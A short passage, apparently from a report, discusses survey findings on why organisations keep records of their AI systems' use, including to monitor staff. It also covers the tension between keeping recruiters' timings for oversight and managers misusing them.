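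The respondents came from 21 countries through an online recruitment service and reported on their own workplaces, so these figures are not reliable estimates for organisations in general. Most of the record-keeping was also for internal use. Some 74% of respondents said one purpose was to monitor or improve the system, while 31% cited legal compliance. Stricter legal duties could have better or worse effects.

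More troublingly, 47% said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations could restrict this use. Recording less about staff would be a poor solution for the hiring screen. An investigator needs timings to check whether recruiters accepted every score without reading the CV, and a manager could use the same timings to push them to work faster. The firm would have to keep the timings but bar managers from using them to rate individual recruiters.
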